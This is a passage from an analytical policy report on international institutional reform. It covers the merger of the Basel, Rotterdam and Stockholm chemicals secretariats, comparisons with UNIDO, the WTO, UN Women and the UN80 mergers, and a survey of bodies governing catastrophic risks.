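| A governing body open to every state | Postponed in 2002, agreed in 2012 |
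| Dues that members must pay to UNEP | Refused, though UNEP got a voluntary scale in 2002 and more from the UN regular budget after 2012 |
| A specialized agency | No agreement in 2009 or 2010, refused in 2012, absent from the 2026 draft |
| Authority over the treaties' COPs | Excluded by the agenda in 2006 and by the co-chairs in 2026 |

Governments consistently agreed to measures that left them free to refuse later. They could ignore the Environment Management Group, pay less than their share on the voluntary scale of contributions, or vote against a resolution in the UN Environment Assembly. Universal membership also fits this pattern, since it gave every state a seat without imposing any duty. Governments refused to create an agency with its own dues, and they kept the powers of the treaties' conferences of the parties out of the talks.

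Another explanation is that nearly everything governments accepted needed only a resolution, whereas an agency needed a treaty and ratification in each country. The two explanations overlap, and the negotiating record is not enough to separate them fully. But the need for ratification cannot explain why the General Assembly consultations collapsed in 2009, because by then the co-chairs were asking only for a resolution.

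The opponents could not have vetoed the agency itself either. About 80 UN members belonged to the EU or the African Union in 2012. By comparison, WHO's constitution had needed ratification by only 26 UN members to enter into force. The EU and African Union governments could have founded the agency by treaty without the United States, but they would have had to pay for it largely by themselves, and UNEP would have continued to operate alongside it.

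## What happened when three chemicals treaties got one secretariat?

While governments at the UN could not agree on a new environmental organization, the parties to three chemicals treaties completed a smaller reform. By February 2012 the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm (BRS) conventions shared one secretariat in Geneva, and since 2013 their conferences of the parties (COPs) have met together. This reform has come closest to the mergers that some WEO plans call for, and outside consultants have reviewed it twice.

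### One chemical, three treaties

The conventions deal with different stages of a chemical's life. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 covers production and use. Its parties must eliminate or restrict persistent organic pollutants (POPs), which break down very slowly and build up in people and animals. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 covers trade without banning any chemicals. It gives importing countries information about listed chemicals and lets each decide whether to accept them, a procedure called prior informed consent. The Basel Convention of 1989 requires similar consent for shipments of hazardous waste and sets standards for treating it.

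PFOA, a long-lasting chemical used in some firefighting foams, falls under all three treaties. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), the Stockholm parties agreed in 2019 to eliminate it, with exemptions for some uses, and the Rotterdam parties added it to their trade list in 2022. Discarded foam comes under Basel's guidance on waste containing persistent organic pollutants. For that guidance to work, the Basel parties must set the concentration of each chemical above which waste needs special treatment. At their 2023 meeting, the Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate methoxychlor, a pesticide, and listed UV-328, a plastics additive. In 2025 the Basel parties set the level for methoxychlor but still had not set one for UV-328.

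Before the reform, each convention had its own managers, lawyers and accounts. Many governments were divided in the same way. Fifty-six countries had a different official contact for each convention, while 72 used the same one for at least two, according to Risby and Amador's evaluation for UNEP and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), *Review of the arrangements adopted pursuant to the "Synergies Decisions"* (2013).

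### From shared offices to shared staff

By 2005 the Rotterdam and Stockholm secretariats had joined Basel's in Geneva, and Switzerland, the host country, called for further integration. Franz Perrez, then Switzerland's environment ambassador, described what followed in a 2013 article for IISD. At the 2006 Stockholm COP, Switzerland, supported by Norway and Senegal, proposed a joint head for the three secretariats. The parties refused, but all three COPs agreed to set up a joint working group.

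The group had 45 members, 15 for each convention, and met in Helsinki, Vienna and Rome between March 2007 and March 2008. Some parties worried that Basel, the oldest of the three treaties, would lose importance. Some developing countries thought the process was too top-down and feared that they would get less money to carry out the treaties. The group's work led to decisions that kept each treaty legally independent and directed any savings towards helping countries implement them.

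The COPs had little left to negotiate because the group had done the detailed bargaining. The BRS Conventions Secretariat's *History of the Synergies Process* records that the Basel parties adopted the group's text in June 2008, the Rotterdam parties that October and the Stockholm parties in May 2009, all without substantive amendments. At their simultaneous meetings in Bali in February 2010, the COPs made the shared services permanent, including legal advice, computing, finance and fund-raising. They also aligned their budget cycles and agreed to appoint a joint head, an idea the Stockholm parties had rejected four years earlier.

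Environmental groups hoped the process would do more than lower overheads. Shortly before the Bali meeting, *An NGO View on Synergies and the ExCOPs* (Lloyd-Smith, 2010) presented it as a possible framework for managing chemicals throughout their life cycle.

Jim Willis, a former head of chemicals control at the US Environmental Protection Agency, became the joint head in April 2011. The parties asked him to design a new structure and have it running by the end of 2012. He published a plan in December 2011, received comments from only six parties and one observer, and put it into effect in February 2012. The plan replaced three teams, one for each convention, with four branches that served all three. The COPs endorsed the arrangement in 2013, more than a year after it had started.

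### Why no treaty had to change

Each convention requires a secretariat, but none specifies how its staff should be organized. The COPs could therefore decide, without amending any treaty, that UNEP should combine the staff it already provided.

In practice each COP's decision depended on the other two, because a joint head or joint legal office could exist only if all three COPs agreed. Going first was fairly safe, because the Basel parties would still have had their own secretariat if the Stockholm parties had refused in May 2009. A country that belonged to two of the treaties voted on two of the decisions and took on no duties under the third treaty.

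Any convention's conference of the parties could have held up the others by changing the text. The working group reduced this risk by having people from all three conventions help write it. Switzerland also helped by paying for studies and meetings.

The single secretariat began work less than four years after the first of the matching decisions, while the Basel Ban Amendment took more than 24 years to enter into force. But the decisions only reorganized staff whom the COPs already controlled. The same method could not have merged the COPs or changed a voting rule set by a treaty.

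### What the conventions kept apart

| | Basel | Rotterdam | Stockholm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Control the movement and treatment of hazardous waste | Share information and respect importers' decisions | Eliminate or restrict POPs |
| Parties in May 2025 | 191 | 167 | 186 |
| Main technical body | Open-ended Working Group | Chemical Review Committee | POPs Review Committee |
| Budget | Its own | Its own | Its own |
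| Global Environment Facility as its financial mechanism | No | No | Yes |
| Staff | BRS secretariat | BRS secretariat and an FAO office in Rome | BRS secretariat |

The Rotterdam Convention's Rome office mainly handles pesticides, while the UNEP staff in Geneva handle industrial chemicals. The 2012 reorganization left the Rome office out, and Risby and Amador found that Willis had not substantively consulted its staff when he first drew up his plan. The Rome staff were still looking for a way to work with the new structure when the evaluation ended. In 2025 the convention still had a second executive secretary, at FAO, in addition to the one it shared with the Basel and Stockholm conventions.

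The COPs remain separate too, although they now hold joint sessions on shared business such as technical assistance. On the last night of the 2025 meetings, their three presidents closed them separately, at 11:55, 11:59 and 12:02.

### What the evaluators found in 2012

The parties wanted to know whether the reform had saved money, helped countries carry out the treaties and protected people's health. Risby and Amador began their evaluation in March 2012, a month after the single secretariat had replaced the joint services they were supposed to assess. They read documents, visited Brazil, the Czech Republic and Uruguay, and interviewed 73 people, 37 of whom worked for the secretariats. They also sent a questionnaire to 179 parties and got 17 replies. Of the 14 countries they chose for interviews, seven did not meaningfully respond. The evaluation therefore provides much better evidence about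 the offices in Geneva than about ministries in other countries.

Willis estimated that the reform would save between $2.28 million and $2.55 million in 2012–13. The savings came from steps such as abolishing two senior posts, giving up office space, travelling less and leasing fewer photocopiers. He also estimated that holding the 2013 COPs back to back would save between $1.20 million and $1.47 million. The first estimate appears to include the second, in which case the meetings account for more than half of the total. Three separate secretariats could have saved much of that money by scheduling their COPs in the same fortnight.

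The evaluators could not check the estimate either, because the secretariat did not give them a baseline. Mexico had already asked for a comparison of the old and new structures' costs. Some parties pointed out that the plan also created four senior posts for the heads of the new branches. Other critics said FAO would have provided meeting rooms in Rome for free. Planned activities worth about $6 million a year fell behind schedule while staff reorganized their offices. The delay should count against the merger, but the money should not, because most of it was for work such as training.

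Risby and Amador rated the reform as strongly relevant to the secretariat and only moderately to weakly relevant to the parties. A single office was more efficient in small ways, such as sending one person to a workshop instead of three. But Brazil and Uruguay had begun coordinating their ministries years before the COPs asked them to. Simpler national reporting could have saved governments work, but it was late. Basel parties still had to report every year and Stockholm parties every four years.

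The regional centres, which train officials and give technical help, felt left out. One told the evaluators, "We should be seen as active partners", and complained that it was expected only to carry out decisions. Most staff interviewed in UNEP's and FAO's regional offices did not know about the work programme that relied on them. Several people said the reform was done "for Geneva".

The evaluators found no substantive evidence that combining the secretariats had reduced anyone's exposure to dangerous chemicals. This was partly because they looked so early, and partly because most developing countries had no baseline measurements to compare against.

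### What later reviews add

The COPs considered this evaluation in 2013 along with the secretariat's own, which the BRS Conventions Secretariat's *2013 Review of arrangements* describes. Risby and Amador had recommended another independent study in 2016, and the British consultancy Moore Stephens did it that year. The BRS Conventions Secretariat's *2017 Review of arrangements* says that the consultants interviewed 100 people and received about 150 survey responses, a clear improvement on the 17 in 2012. But the responses came from secretariat staff, UN bodies and regional centres as well as governments, and the study's steering committee included the heads of the secretariats under review.

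*Lessons Learned from the BRS Conventions Synergies Process* (Boljkovac, Schally and Dodds, 2026) reports that the consultants found clear organizational benefits, but that the gains were "primarily incremental and managerial rather than transformative". Boljkovac and colleagues are more enthusiastic. They think the reform pooled expertise, made aid more coherent and raised the conventions' profile, partly because the joint head outranks most of the earlier ones. They do not quantify these benefits, and they call the savings for donor countries "hopefully significant". Boljkovac advises one of the regional centres and Dodds has long campaigned for clustering, so the consultants' judgment deserves more weight.

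A larger obstacle was the lack of money for the work itself. By 2017, developing countries needed far more money to phase out old industrial chemicals, monitor pollution and treat waste than the Stockholm Convention's financial mechanism could provide. Many also lacked laboratories and trained staff. A secretariat that saves a million dollars a year can do little about these shortages.

### Three conferences in one fortnight

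Perrez wrote that holding the COPs together in 2013 ensured better participation by developing countries. This is plausible, but the 2025 meetings, which drew more than 1,600 people to Geneva, also showed how joint meetings can go wrong.

On 1 May the Basel parties decided to let their compliance committee recommend punitive measures against countries that had not reported for more than five years. The next day, the Latin American and Caribbean group asked to reopen the decision. It later said, together with the African and Arab groups, that delegates had overlooked the paragraph on these measures because the session overlapped with the ministers' meeting. The parties eventually softened the wording. In the Stockholm talks, negotiations on a complicated group of plastics additives ran into the second week, after many countries' experts had gone home.

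During a dispute among Eastern European countries, two countries blocked the region's nominations, so none of the three conventions' COPs could fill the region's seats on their governing bureaux or expert committees. The two countries might well have done the same at separate meetings, but sharing a secretariat gave nobody the power to stop them.

### The asbestos test

A better test of the reform is whether it helped the conventions control a larger number of dangerous chemicals. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a good case because the science has not been the main obstacle to listing it under the Rotterdam Convention. The World Health Organization recognizes it as a cause of cancer, the convention's expert committee has recommended listing it, and the COP has agreed that it meets every criterion. Listing would require exporters to respect each importing country's decision on whether to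 accept chrysotile, but would not ban it.

The COP can add a chemical to the list only by consensus, so a single party can block a listing. In 2011 a UN spokesman named Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam among the countries that objected to listing chrysotile asbestos, according to Insurance Journal (2011). The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* reports accusations against a different group: Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Zimbabwe, India and Vietnam. After another refusal in 2017, Arthur Frank of Drexel University called it "the tyranny of the minority" in Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*.

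The deadlock continued in 2025. Chrysotile had been on the agenda for 20 years, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that some major producers still opposed listing it. The parties deferred the decision to their next COP, planned for Panama in April 2027. They agreed on two of the ten proposed listings, both for pesticides that countries using them had previously kept off the list.

The Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos, another pesticide, with a long list of temporary exemptions. Days later, many of the same governments, meeting in the same building with the same secretariat, could not agree under the Rotterdam Convention to share information when it is traded.

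The treaties' rules help explain this. The Stockholm parties can add a chemical by a three-fourths vote if they fail to reach consensus, and they can offer a worried country an exemption, but the Rotterdam parties can do neither. Some countries also feared the commercial effects of a Rotterdam listing. Rotterdam Convention (2025), the draft record of the meeting, reports Brazil's complaint that private certification schemes treat listed pesticides as banned. Others argued that farmers had no affordable substitute. In the debates on two other pesticides, supporters of listing cited a study that found no conclusive evidence that listing affected prices or trade.

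Closer ties among treaties gave some delegates a reason to object to listing chemicals. Several opposed listing methyl bromide, a fumigant, unless the listing avoided overlap with the Montreal Protocol. One said the mercury convention already regulated trade in mercury, and another warned that extra requirements for mercury could conflict with efforts to make the BRS conventions more efficient. The EU replied that listing mercury would complement the mercury convention and proposed joint guidance, but the parties listed neither substance.

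Supporters of chrysotile controls have tried to get around the veto. In 2023 they proposed a new annex for chemicals that the COP had failed to list, which would bind only the countries that ratified it. This required amending the treaty, and the vote fell slightly short of the three fourths needed. Brazil later proposed a permanent committee on the convention's effectiveness. The EU and others opposed it, and the 2025 COP settled for helping members of the expert committee participate fully.

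The chrysotile deadlock shows how little administrative reform can do when a few countries want to prevent a decision. It does not prove that the shared secretariat failed at its job, because the dispute began before the merger and removing a country's veto was not the merger's purpose. In 2022, the Rotterdam parties listed PFOA and a flame retardant after the Stockholm parties had acted on both, but they might have done this with separate secretariats too.

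Measuring protection directly would be harder. The Stockholm Convention has a programme that tracks levels of persistent organic pollutants. If those levels fall, the main causes will probably be bans and safer disposal, and it would be difficult to isolate the effect of a shared legal office.

### Why mercury stayed outside

Governments finished negotiating the Minamata Convention on mercury in January 2013, less than a year after the three secretariats merged. Perrez thought the new convention needed to join the BRS structure. It has much in common with the other three, since it covers production, trade and waste for one hazardous substance. Its parties nevertheless kept a separate secretariat, also in Geneva.

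Membership may be part of the reason. The United States had joined the mercury convention but none of the BRS treaties, so in a joint secretariat it would have shared a chief and staff with three treaties at whose COPs it had no vote. The parties to a new convention also have reason to want staff who work only on its problem while it is getting started.

The mercury convention still gets some of the benefits of a shared secretariat. It buys services from the BRS secretariat at cost, and in 2025 the BRS COPs asked for a more stable arrangement. The two sides can also coordinate rules while keeping separate secretariats. EnviroNews Nigeria's *BRS COPs updates technical guidelines on mercury waste* reports that the Basel parties decided to update their guidance on mercury waste after the mercury parties set limits that define it.

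This weakens the case for Andersen's 2026 suggestion to add the mercury convention to the BRS structure. Separate management may still waste money, but showing that would require comparing what the two secretariats spend on similar work. If most of the possible savings come from services that the mercury convention already buys, a full merger would save little more.

### Could the biodiversity treaties copy it?

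Boljkovac and colleagues propose a similar process for the three main biodiversity treaties whose secretariats UNEP provides: the Convention on Biological Diversity, CITES and the convention on migratory species. UNEP's council had already encouraged closer cooperation among treaties in 2002, naming both chemicals and biodiversity. Since then, the heads of several biodiversity secretariats have formed a liaison group, and governments have held informal talks known as the Bern Process, but the secretariats remain separate.

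The chemicals secretariats were already in the same city when they merged, whereas the biodiversity secretariats are in Montreal, Geneva and Bonn. Boljkovac and colleagues call location a "second-order issue" in an age of online work, but also say that copying the BRS model in full would probably require moving everyone to one place. The hosts would probably resist, as some governments did when Mexico tried to bring more secretariats to Nairobi. A transfer can fail even with wide support. Governments spent ten years trying to bring the Ramsar Convention on wetlands under UNEP, but the plan fell through at the last moment.

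The treaties also work in different ways. CITES relies on permits and border checks, and its standing committee can recommend that countries suspend trade with a member that breaks the rules. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, governments mainly write national plans and report on them. Different ministries often lead the talks on each treaty, and parties may suspect that their contributions would pay for another treaty's priorities. The BRS conventions had some of these differences, but they all dealt with hazardous substances.

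Because of these obstacles, Boljkovac and colleagues propose a more cautious plan than their comparison with the BRS conventions suggests. They recommend shared reporting tools, joint training, a common help desk and perhaps a new source of funds for projects that serve several treaties. They advise against starting with joint COPs or pooled budgets. The plan is sensible because most of the recommended steps would be useful even if the secretariats never merged. It follows the BRS model more in its shared services than in its single secretariat.

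They think governments could complete the process by 2030. That may be realistic for common forms and training, but it is too optimistic for a merger of staff. All three COPs would have to agree, and in the paper's timetable the next meeting of the migratory species convention is in 2029. The chemicals conventions took almost three years to get from their last matching decision to a single secretariat. At the same pace, the biodiversity treaties would have one in about 2032, if no COP refused or changed the text.

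## Why did other international bodies merge or gain status when this one did not?

Governments combined the staff of the chemicals treaties without a new treaty or pressure from any great power, so reform doesn't always require either. They have made much larger changes elsewhere. They turned a UN industrial body into a specialized agency, founded the WTO, and merged four UN bodies for women into one. Under UN80 they are now deciding on further mergers. These cases make some of the usual explanations for why the WEO stalled harder to believe, though they can't prove the actual cause.

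### UNIDO won agency status and then lost members

The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) is UNEP's closest precedent. The General Assembly created it by resolution in 1966, six years before UNEP. The developing countries of the G77 wanted it to have more independence and money to help them industrialize. At a conference in Lima in March 1975, governments adopted a declaration that recommended agency status. Only the United States voted against it. The Assembly endorsed the recommendation in September 1975. After a first round of talks failed in 1978, governments adopted a constitution for the new agency in April 1979.

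At least 80 states had to ratify UNIDO's constitution, then consult one another and agree that it should enter into force. The second condition mattered because members' dues would replace UNIDO's money from the UN regular budget, so poorer members had reason to wait for the large contributors to ratify. The United States ratified in 1983. The constitution entered into force in June 1985, and UNIDO became a specialized agency that December, more than ten years after the Lima conference.

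Canada left UNIDO in 1993, and the United States, which paid about a quarter of the dues, left at the end of 1996. UNIDO cut its staff and narrowed its work. The United Kingdom left at the end of 2012, after a government review judged UNIDO poor value for money, and France left two years later. Agency status may not have made UNIDO worse at its work, and donors unhappy with a UN programme could also have cut voluntary payments. But a programme would have kept its share of the UN regular budget.

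UNEP's supporters in 2012 could probably have reached UNIDO's threshold of 80 ratifications too, but the G77, which had been united behind UNIDO, was split over UNEP.

### The WTO left no old treaty to stay in

The first attempt to found a trade organization failed. In 1948, 53 governments signed a charter for an International Trade Organization, but the United States, which had led the talks, never ratified it. The GATT, meant to be temporary, governed trade for the next 47 years.

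During the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, negotiators knew that some countries might refuse the new rules. Amending the GATT would have let those countries keep their rights under the old text, so governments wrote a separate treaty creating the WTO. They signed it in Marrakesh in April 1994, and it took effect on 1 January 1995. The United States and the European Communities (now the EU) then withdrew from the old GATT, which ended a year after the WTO began. A country that stayed out of the WTO would have lost its treaty right to low tariffs in the world's two largest markets. Parties that withdrew together from an environmental treaty could not make a comparable threat.

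Canada proposed the organization in 1990 and the Europeans supported it, but the United States agreed only in December 1993. The Americans had always wanted the rest of the package, especially the rules on patents and services. Those patent rules also show that governments can borrow from a treaty without taking it over. They oblige WTO members to follow the main provisions of an older convention on industrial property, which the World Intellectual Property Organization still administers.

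The WTO's stronger procedure for settling disputes worked for about 25 years. Since December 2019, its appeals body has had too few members to hear cases because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses a case can still appeal, but the appeal cannot be decided. The broad trade round that members launched in Doha in 2001 never produced the package they had planned.

### UN Women needed only a resolution

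In July 2010 the General Assembly merged four bodies into UN Women: two offices of the UN Secretariat, a development fund, and a research institute in Santo Domingo. A panel on UN reform had recommended a single body less than four years earlier. All four were under the Assembly's authority, so no parliament had to ratify anything, and every UN member was automatically covered. The merger included no treaty, and the committee that monitors the convention on discrimination against women stayed separate. Its support staff had already moved to the UN human rights office in 2008.

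Governments still had to settle who would control the new body. They gave it a 41-member board, with 35 seats divided among the world's regions, four reserved for the largest donors, and two for developing countries that contribute.

Governments also agreed that UN Women needed at least $500 million a year, about twice the combined budget of the four bodies it replaced. It raised less than half of that in its first year. *Controversy Over Merger Of UN Women And UNFPA Continues* (Cullinan, 2026) puts UN Women's 2024 spending at $669 million, so it did eventually get the money, though its cause was popular and might have attracted some of that funding without a merger.

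UN Women's influence over the rest of the UN is less certain. It is supposed to coordinate other agencies' work on gender equality, much as UNEP is for the environment. In September 2026 its head, Sima Bahous, told its board that expertise and resources for this work were weakening across the UN system, according to the United Nations' *(1st meeting) UN-Women Executive Board, Second Regular Session 2026* (2026). The merger gave UN Women no power over other agencies' budgets.

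### What UN80 had decided by late 2026

The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Action Plan* (2025) set out 31 work packages to be delivered by December 2026, several of which proposed mergers or closures.

| Proposal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Merge the UN System Staff College into the UN Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR) | Approved by the General Assembly on 3 September |
| Merge UN Women with UNFPA, the UN's reproductive health agency | Undecided on 9 September, after both boards had asked for more evidence |
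| Merge the UN Development Programme with the UN Office for Project Services | Assessment due in February, no Assembly resolution by 3 September |
| Move a social development research institute into the UN University | Planned in February, no Assembly resolution by 3 September |
| Close UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV and AIDS | Rejected by its board on 26 October in favour of a smaller body |

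The training merger passed by 132 votes to 4, with one abstention, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly*. Russia had first moved to postpone it and lost by 60 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions. Many governments that voted for the merger disliked how it had come about. Italy, which hosts the Staff College in Turin, complained that the first draft had arrived by email on a Friday night in August. Switzerland, where UNITAR is based, thought the analysis was insufficient but voted in favour, noting that this was the only resolution from UN80's structural reforms to have come before member states so far.

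The merger put few jobs and little money at stake. Arete News' *U.N. training merger to cut staffing by 26% under UN80 reforms* (2026) reports that the new institute will have 153 staff, which implies about 207 before the cut. The merger should save $5.5 million to $7 million and have one-time costs of $7 million to $9 million. If the savings recur every year, they will cover those costs within 12 to 20 months. Japan asked who would make the voluntary contributions needed to pay for the transition. According to the Staff College (UNSSC), the new institute will open on 1 January 2027 and the transition will take the rest of that year, so nobody can judge its performance yet.

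Merging UN Women with UNFPA would be a much larger step, and governments have examined it more closely. In April 2026, an assessment team set up by the UN found that the two had distinct mandates and little overlap in their work. It still called a merger "technically sound" under certain conditions, and estimated that it would save $32 million to $38 million a year. The two bodies together spent about $2.2 billion in 2024, according to Cullinan's figures, so the merger would save less than 2 per cent of that.

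The funding of UN Women and UNFPA might also be hard to combine. PassBlue's *Doubts risks abound over a possible merger of 2 UN entities* (2026) notes that UN Women gets part of its income from members' assessed dues, while UNFPA relies on voluntary and earmarked funds. More than 1,400 feminist organizations and individuals urged the Secretary-General to drop the merger plan.

UNFPA (2026) quotes decisions in which the governing boards of UNFPA and UN Women both found the information "insufficient" to recommend a merger. UN Women's board added that nobody could guarantee that the two mandates would be protected. The boards asked for alternatives, and the agencies proposed closer work in each country, a joint strategy on violence against women, and shared data and services. Their joint analysis found that a merger could bring larger gains in the long run, while the alternatives would bring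 smaller gains at a lower transition cost. Governments had made much the same choice between merging environmental bodies and having them cooperate.

UNAIDS survived, but in a much reduced form. *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the programme had already cut its staff from 608 to 294, with only 19 left at its Geneva headquarters. The working group whose report the board considered wanted ten UN agencies and the World Bank to do most of the technical work, with a small secretariat to coordinate them.

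### The cases side by side

The WEO has two rows in the table because the UNEO faced different obstacles from the plans that would also have absorbed the treaties.

| Case | One authority over all the parts? | Treaty change needed? | Large power pushing? | Reward for joining? | Did performance improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDO, 1985 | Yes, the General Assembly | A founding treaty | No, the G77 pushed | Help for poor countries, little for donors | Unclear, and it lost members and money |
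| WTO, 1995 | Mostly, the GATT's members | A new treaty to replace the old | Yes, the United States and the Europeans | Access to markets | Better dispute settlement until 2019 |
| UN Women, 2010 | Yes, the General Assembly | No | Not decisive, since support was broad | None needed | More money, uncertain influence |
| BRS secretariat, 2012 | No, three COPs | No | No, Switzerland led | Savings promised for work in poorer countries | Modest administrative gains |
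| Training institutes, 2026 | Yes, the General Assembly | No | No, the Secretary-General pushed | None needed | Too early to say |
| UNFPA and UN Women | Yes, the General Assembly | No | No, the Secretary-General pushed | None needed | Undecided |
| UNEO | Yes, for UNEP | A founding treaty | France and the EU, against US opposition | Little | Never created |
| WEO that absorbs treaties | No, many COPs | Many amendments | No | Little | Never created |

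### Which explanations hold up?

Legal hurdles explain only part of the difference. Governments founded both UNIDO and the WTO by treaty, while the proposed merger of UN Women and UNFPA has stalled even though it needs no ratification. Legal requirements probably did make delay easier. UNIDO's supporters had to sustain their plan for a decade, and the UNEO's supporters could have expected a similar wait. A WEO that absorbed the treaties would face a much more serious legal obstacle. Only the WTO overcame a comparable one, and it could do so because countries needed access to its members' markets.

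An organization's legal form also affects how easily governments can merge it later. The General Assembly endorsed UN80 in a July 2025 resolution. Global Issues' *UN80 initiative should be 'inclusive and transparent', recognises General Assembly* (2025) reports that the resolution called on specialized agencies to align their own reforms "as appropriate", which left the choice to them. None of the mergers in the table above would combine two specialized agencies. If UNEP had become a specialized agency, the Assembly could no longer have reorganized it by resolution.

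Trade offers the best evidence that great-power backing matters. The 1948 plan failed without American ratification, while the WTO had it and succeeded. But the G77 got UNIDO started even though the United States voted against it, and Switzerland is not a great power. The EU's support was not enough for the UNEO, although the EU is a very large donor. It may matter more whether an organization can operate without the countries that oppose it. A joint secretariat for three treaties can operate without American support, but an agency financed by dues would find that much harder, as UNIDO did in 1996.

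North–South distrust was at least as strong in 1975 as in 2012, so distrust alone cannot explain the different results. In 1975 the South was united and wanted the new agency because its purpose was to help poor countries industrialize. Poor countries stood to gain less from an environmental agency, which might also have brought new obligations. Governments addressed the question of who would control UN Women by dividing the seats on its board. A similar compromise might have reassured some developing countries about a WEO, but it would not have given Brazil or India a reason to want one.

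There is less evidence that secretariats blocked reform to protect their autonomy. The clearest case is UNAIDS, whose head, Winnie Byanyima, thanked the countries and activists who had "fought for the future of UNAIDS", but even there the board made the decision. Treaty secretariats had little reason to resist the UNEO, which would have left them alone, so their resistance cannot explain why governments refused it in 2012. They would have had more reason to resist a full merger of the treaties, but governments kept that off the agenda, so their resistance was never tested.

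The training institutes merged despite weak evidence that merging would help. Russia said the plan contained no full assessment of its advantages and disadvantages, and China, which voted for the merger, wanted future reforms to rest on data. The proposal for UN Women and UNFPA had much more analysis behind it but made less progress. Governments seem to demand good evidence mainly when a reform threatens something they value. This may be reasonable, since a mistake over a staff college would do less harm than one over maternal health. Advocates of a WEO never produced a convincing estimate of its benefits either, but a better one would probably not have persuaded governments that expected to lose control or pay more.

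The most plausible explanation for the UNEO's failure is that large contributors opposed it, the South was divided, and joining offered no strong reward. A WEO that absorbed treaties faced another important obstacle, because no single authority controlled those treaties.

### Too few cases

The table has too few cases to separate the effects of the five conditions. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, but the table has only eight rows, two of which are versions of the WEO. The WTO had both the backing of large powers and a strong reward for joining, so its success cannot show which mattered more. UN Women and the training institutes both had a single authority over the bodies to be merged and no need for a treaty, so those two conditions are just as hard to separate.

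The cases also influenced one another. When Chirac proposed the UNEO in 2003, the United States had already left UNIDO, and donors could see what had happened to UNIDO's budget. Most of the cases are successes, which people remember better than proposals that failed in committee. A fairer test would cover every serious proposal since 1945 for a merger or a new agency.

The decision on merging UN Women and UNFPA could help answer this question, because the merger needs only one authority's approval and no treaty, but faces organized opposition. If governments approve it, that would suggest an easy legal route can overcome considerable resistance. A refusal would make it harder to blame treaty law for the failure of the WEO. The Center on International Cooperation's *High-Level Week Is Over, Now the Real Work Begins* notes that the Assembly session that must decide what becomes of UN80 runs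 until September 2027, more than eight months after Guterres leaves office.

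## What would an umbrella body on catastrophic risk bring together?

The only merger that UN80 has put through so far joins two institutes that answer to the General Assembly. Most institutions that deal with catastrophic risks don't answer to it, and the largest have their own treaties, members and money, so no single authority could order them to combine.

In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) mapped these institutions for the Global Challenges Foundation, which also published the plan for a Global Environment Agency. They counted a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly kill a tenth of the world's population. They found treaties for some dangers, almost nothing for others, and no central body with the power to foresee catastrophes or coordinate a response. Their figures date from 2019, and the table gives more recent figures for most bodies.

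| Danger | Main body | Legal basis | Members | Staff or money | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Its statute (1957) and agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 180 states | About 2,500 staff, regular budget above €400 million a year | Inspects nuclear material, reports violations to the Security Council |
| Chemical weapons | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | 193 states | About 500 staff and €70 million a year (2019) | Inspects chemical plants and weapons sites |
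| Biological weapons | Implementation Support Unit | Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Nearly 190 states | Three staff (2019) | None |
| Pandemics | WHO | Its constitution (1948) | Almost every state, but no longer the United States | $4.2 billion for 2026–27 | Declares emergencies, gives advice, adopts treaties |
| Disasters | UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) | General Assembly resolutions | None of its own | Mostly voluntary contributions | Tracks progress on voluntary targets |
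| Asteroids | A warning network and a mission-planning group | Recommendations of the UN's space committee | Observatories and space agencies | Participants pay their own costs | Share warnings, study ways to deflect asteroids |
| Climate change | Secretariat of the UN climate convention | The convention (1992) and the Paris Agreement (2015) | 198 parties | Core budget of €81.5 million for 2026–27 | Serves the COP, which decides by consensus |
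| Artificial intelligence | UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly resolution (2025) | 40 experts, no states | UN staff support it | Publishes an annual report |

### Who can inspect

These bodies differ most in whether they can check what governments do. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let IAEA inspectors verify it. If a government breaks the rules, the agency cannot impose penalties itself, but its board can report the government to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

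The OPCW also sends inspectors to sites that governments have declared. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection at an undeclared site in another member's territory, though none did in the convention's first 25 years.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 2019 a unit of three people served it, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had a staff of about 500. Governments agreed in 2022 to add a fourth post to the unit.

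This contrast does not reflect the size of the two dangers. A chemical attack can kill thousands of people, but its effects do not spread from person to person. *Existential Risk* (2017), a report by the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, describes engineered pandemics as a serious existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently cut short human progress.

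The better explanation is that governments never agreed on how to verify the ban on biological weapons. The same equipment and pathogens can serve vaccine research or a weapons programme, which makes checks both more necessary and harder to design. Negotiators tried to write an inspection system, but the talks failed in 2001. The unit is small partly because governments have given it little to do.

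Biological dangers also fall under several bodies. Suppose an unusual form of plague broke out and a neighbouring country suspected an attack. WHO would help to contain the disease and, if the affected government agreed, look for its source. The neighbour could complain to the Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention, or ask the UN Secretary-General to send a team of experts. Each route has a different purpose, and health officials have reason to keep their work separate from accusations of warfare. The Global Priorities Project notes that linking public health to security caused political controversy when governments revised WHO's health regulations.

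These regimes also differ in membership. Israel belongs to the IAEA and WHO but has joined neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Biological Weapons Convention. An umbrella body that made decisions for all of them would face the same voting problem as a merged environmental organization.

### Dangers with no body of their own

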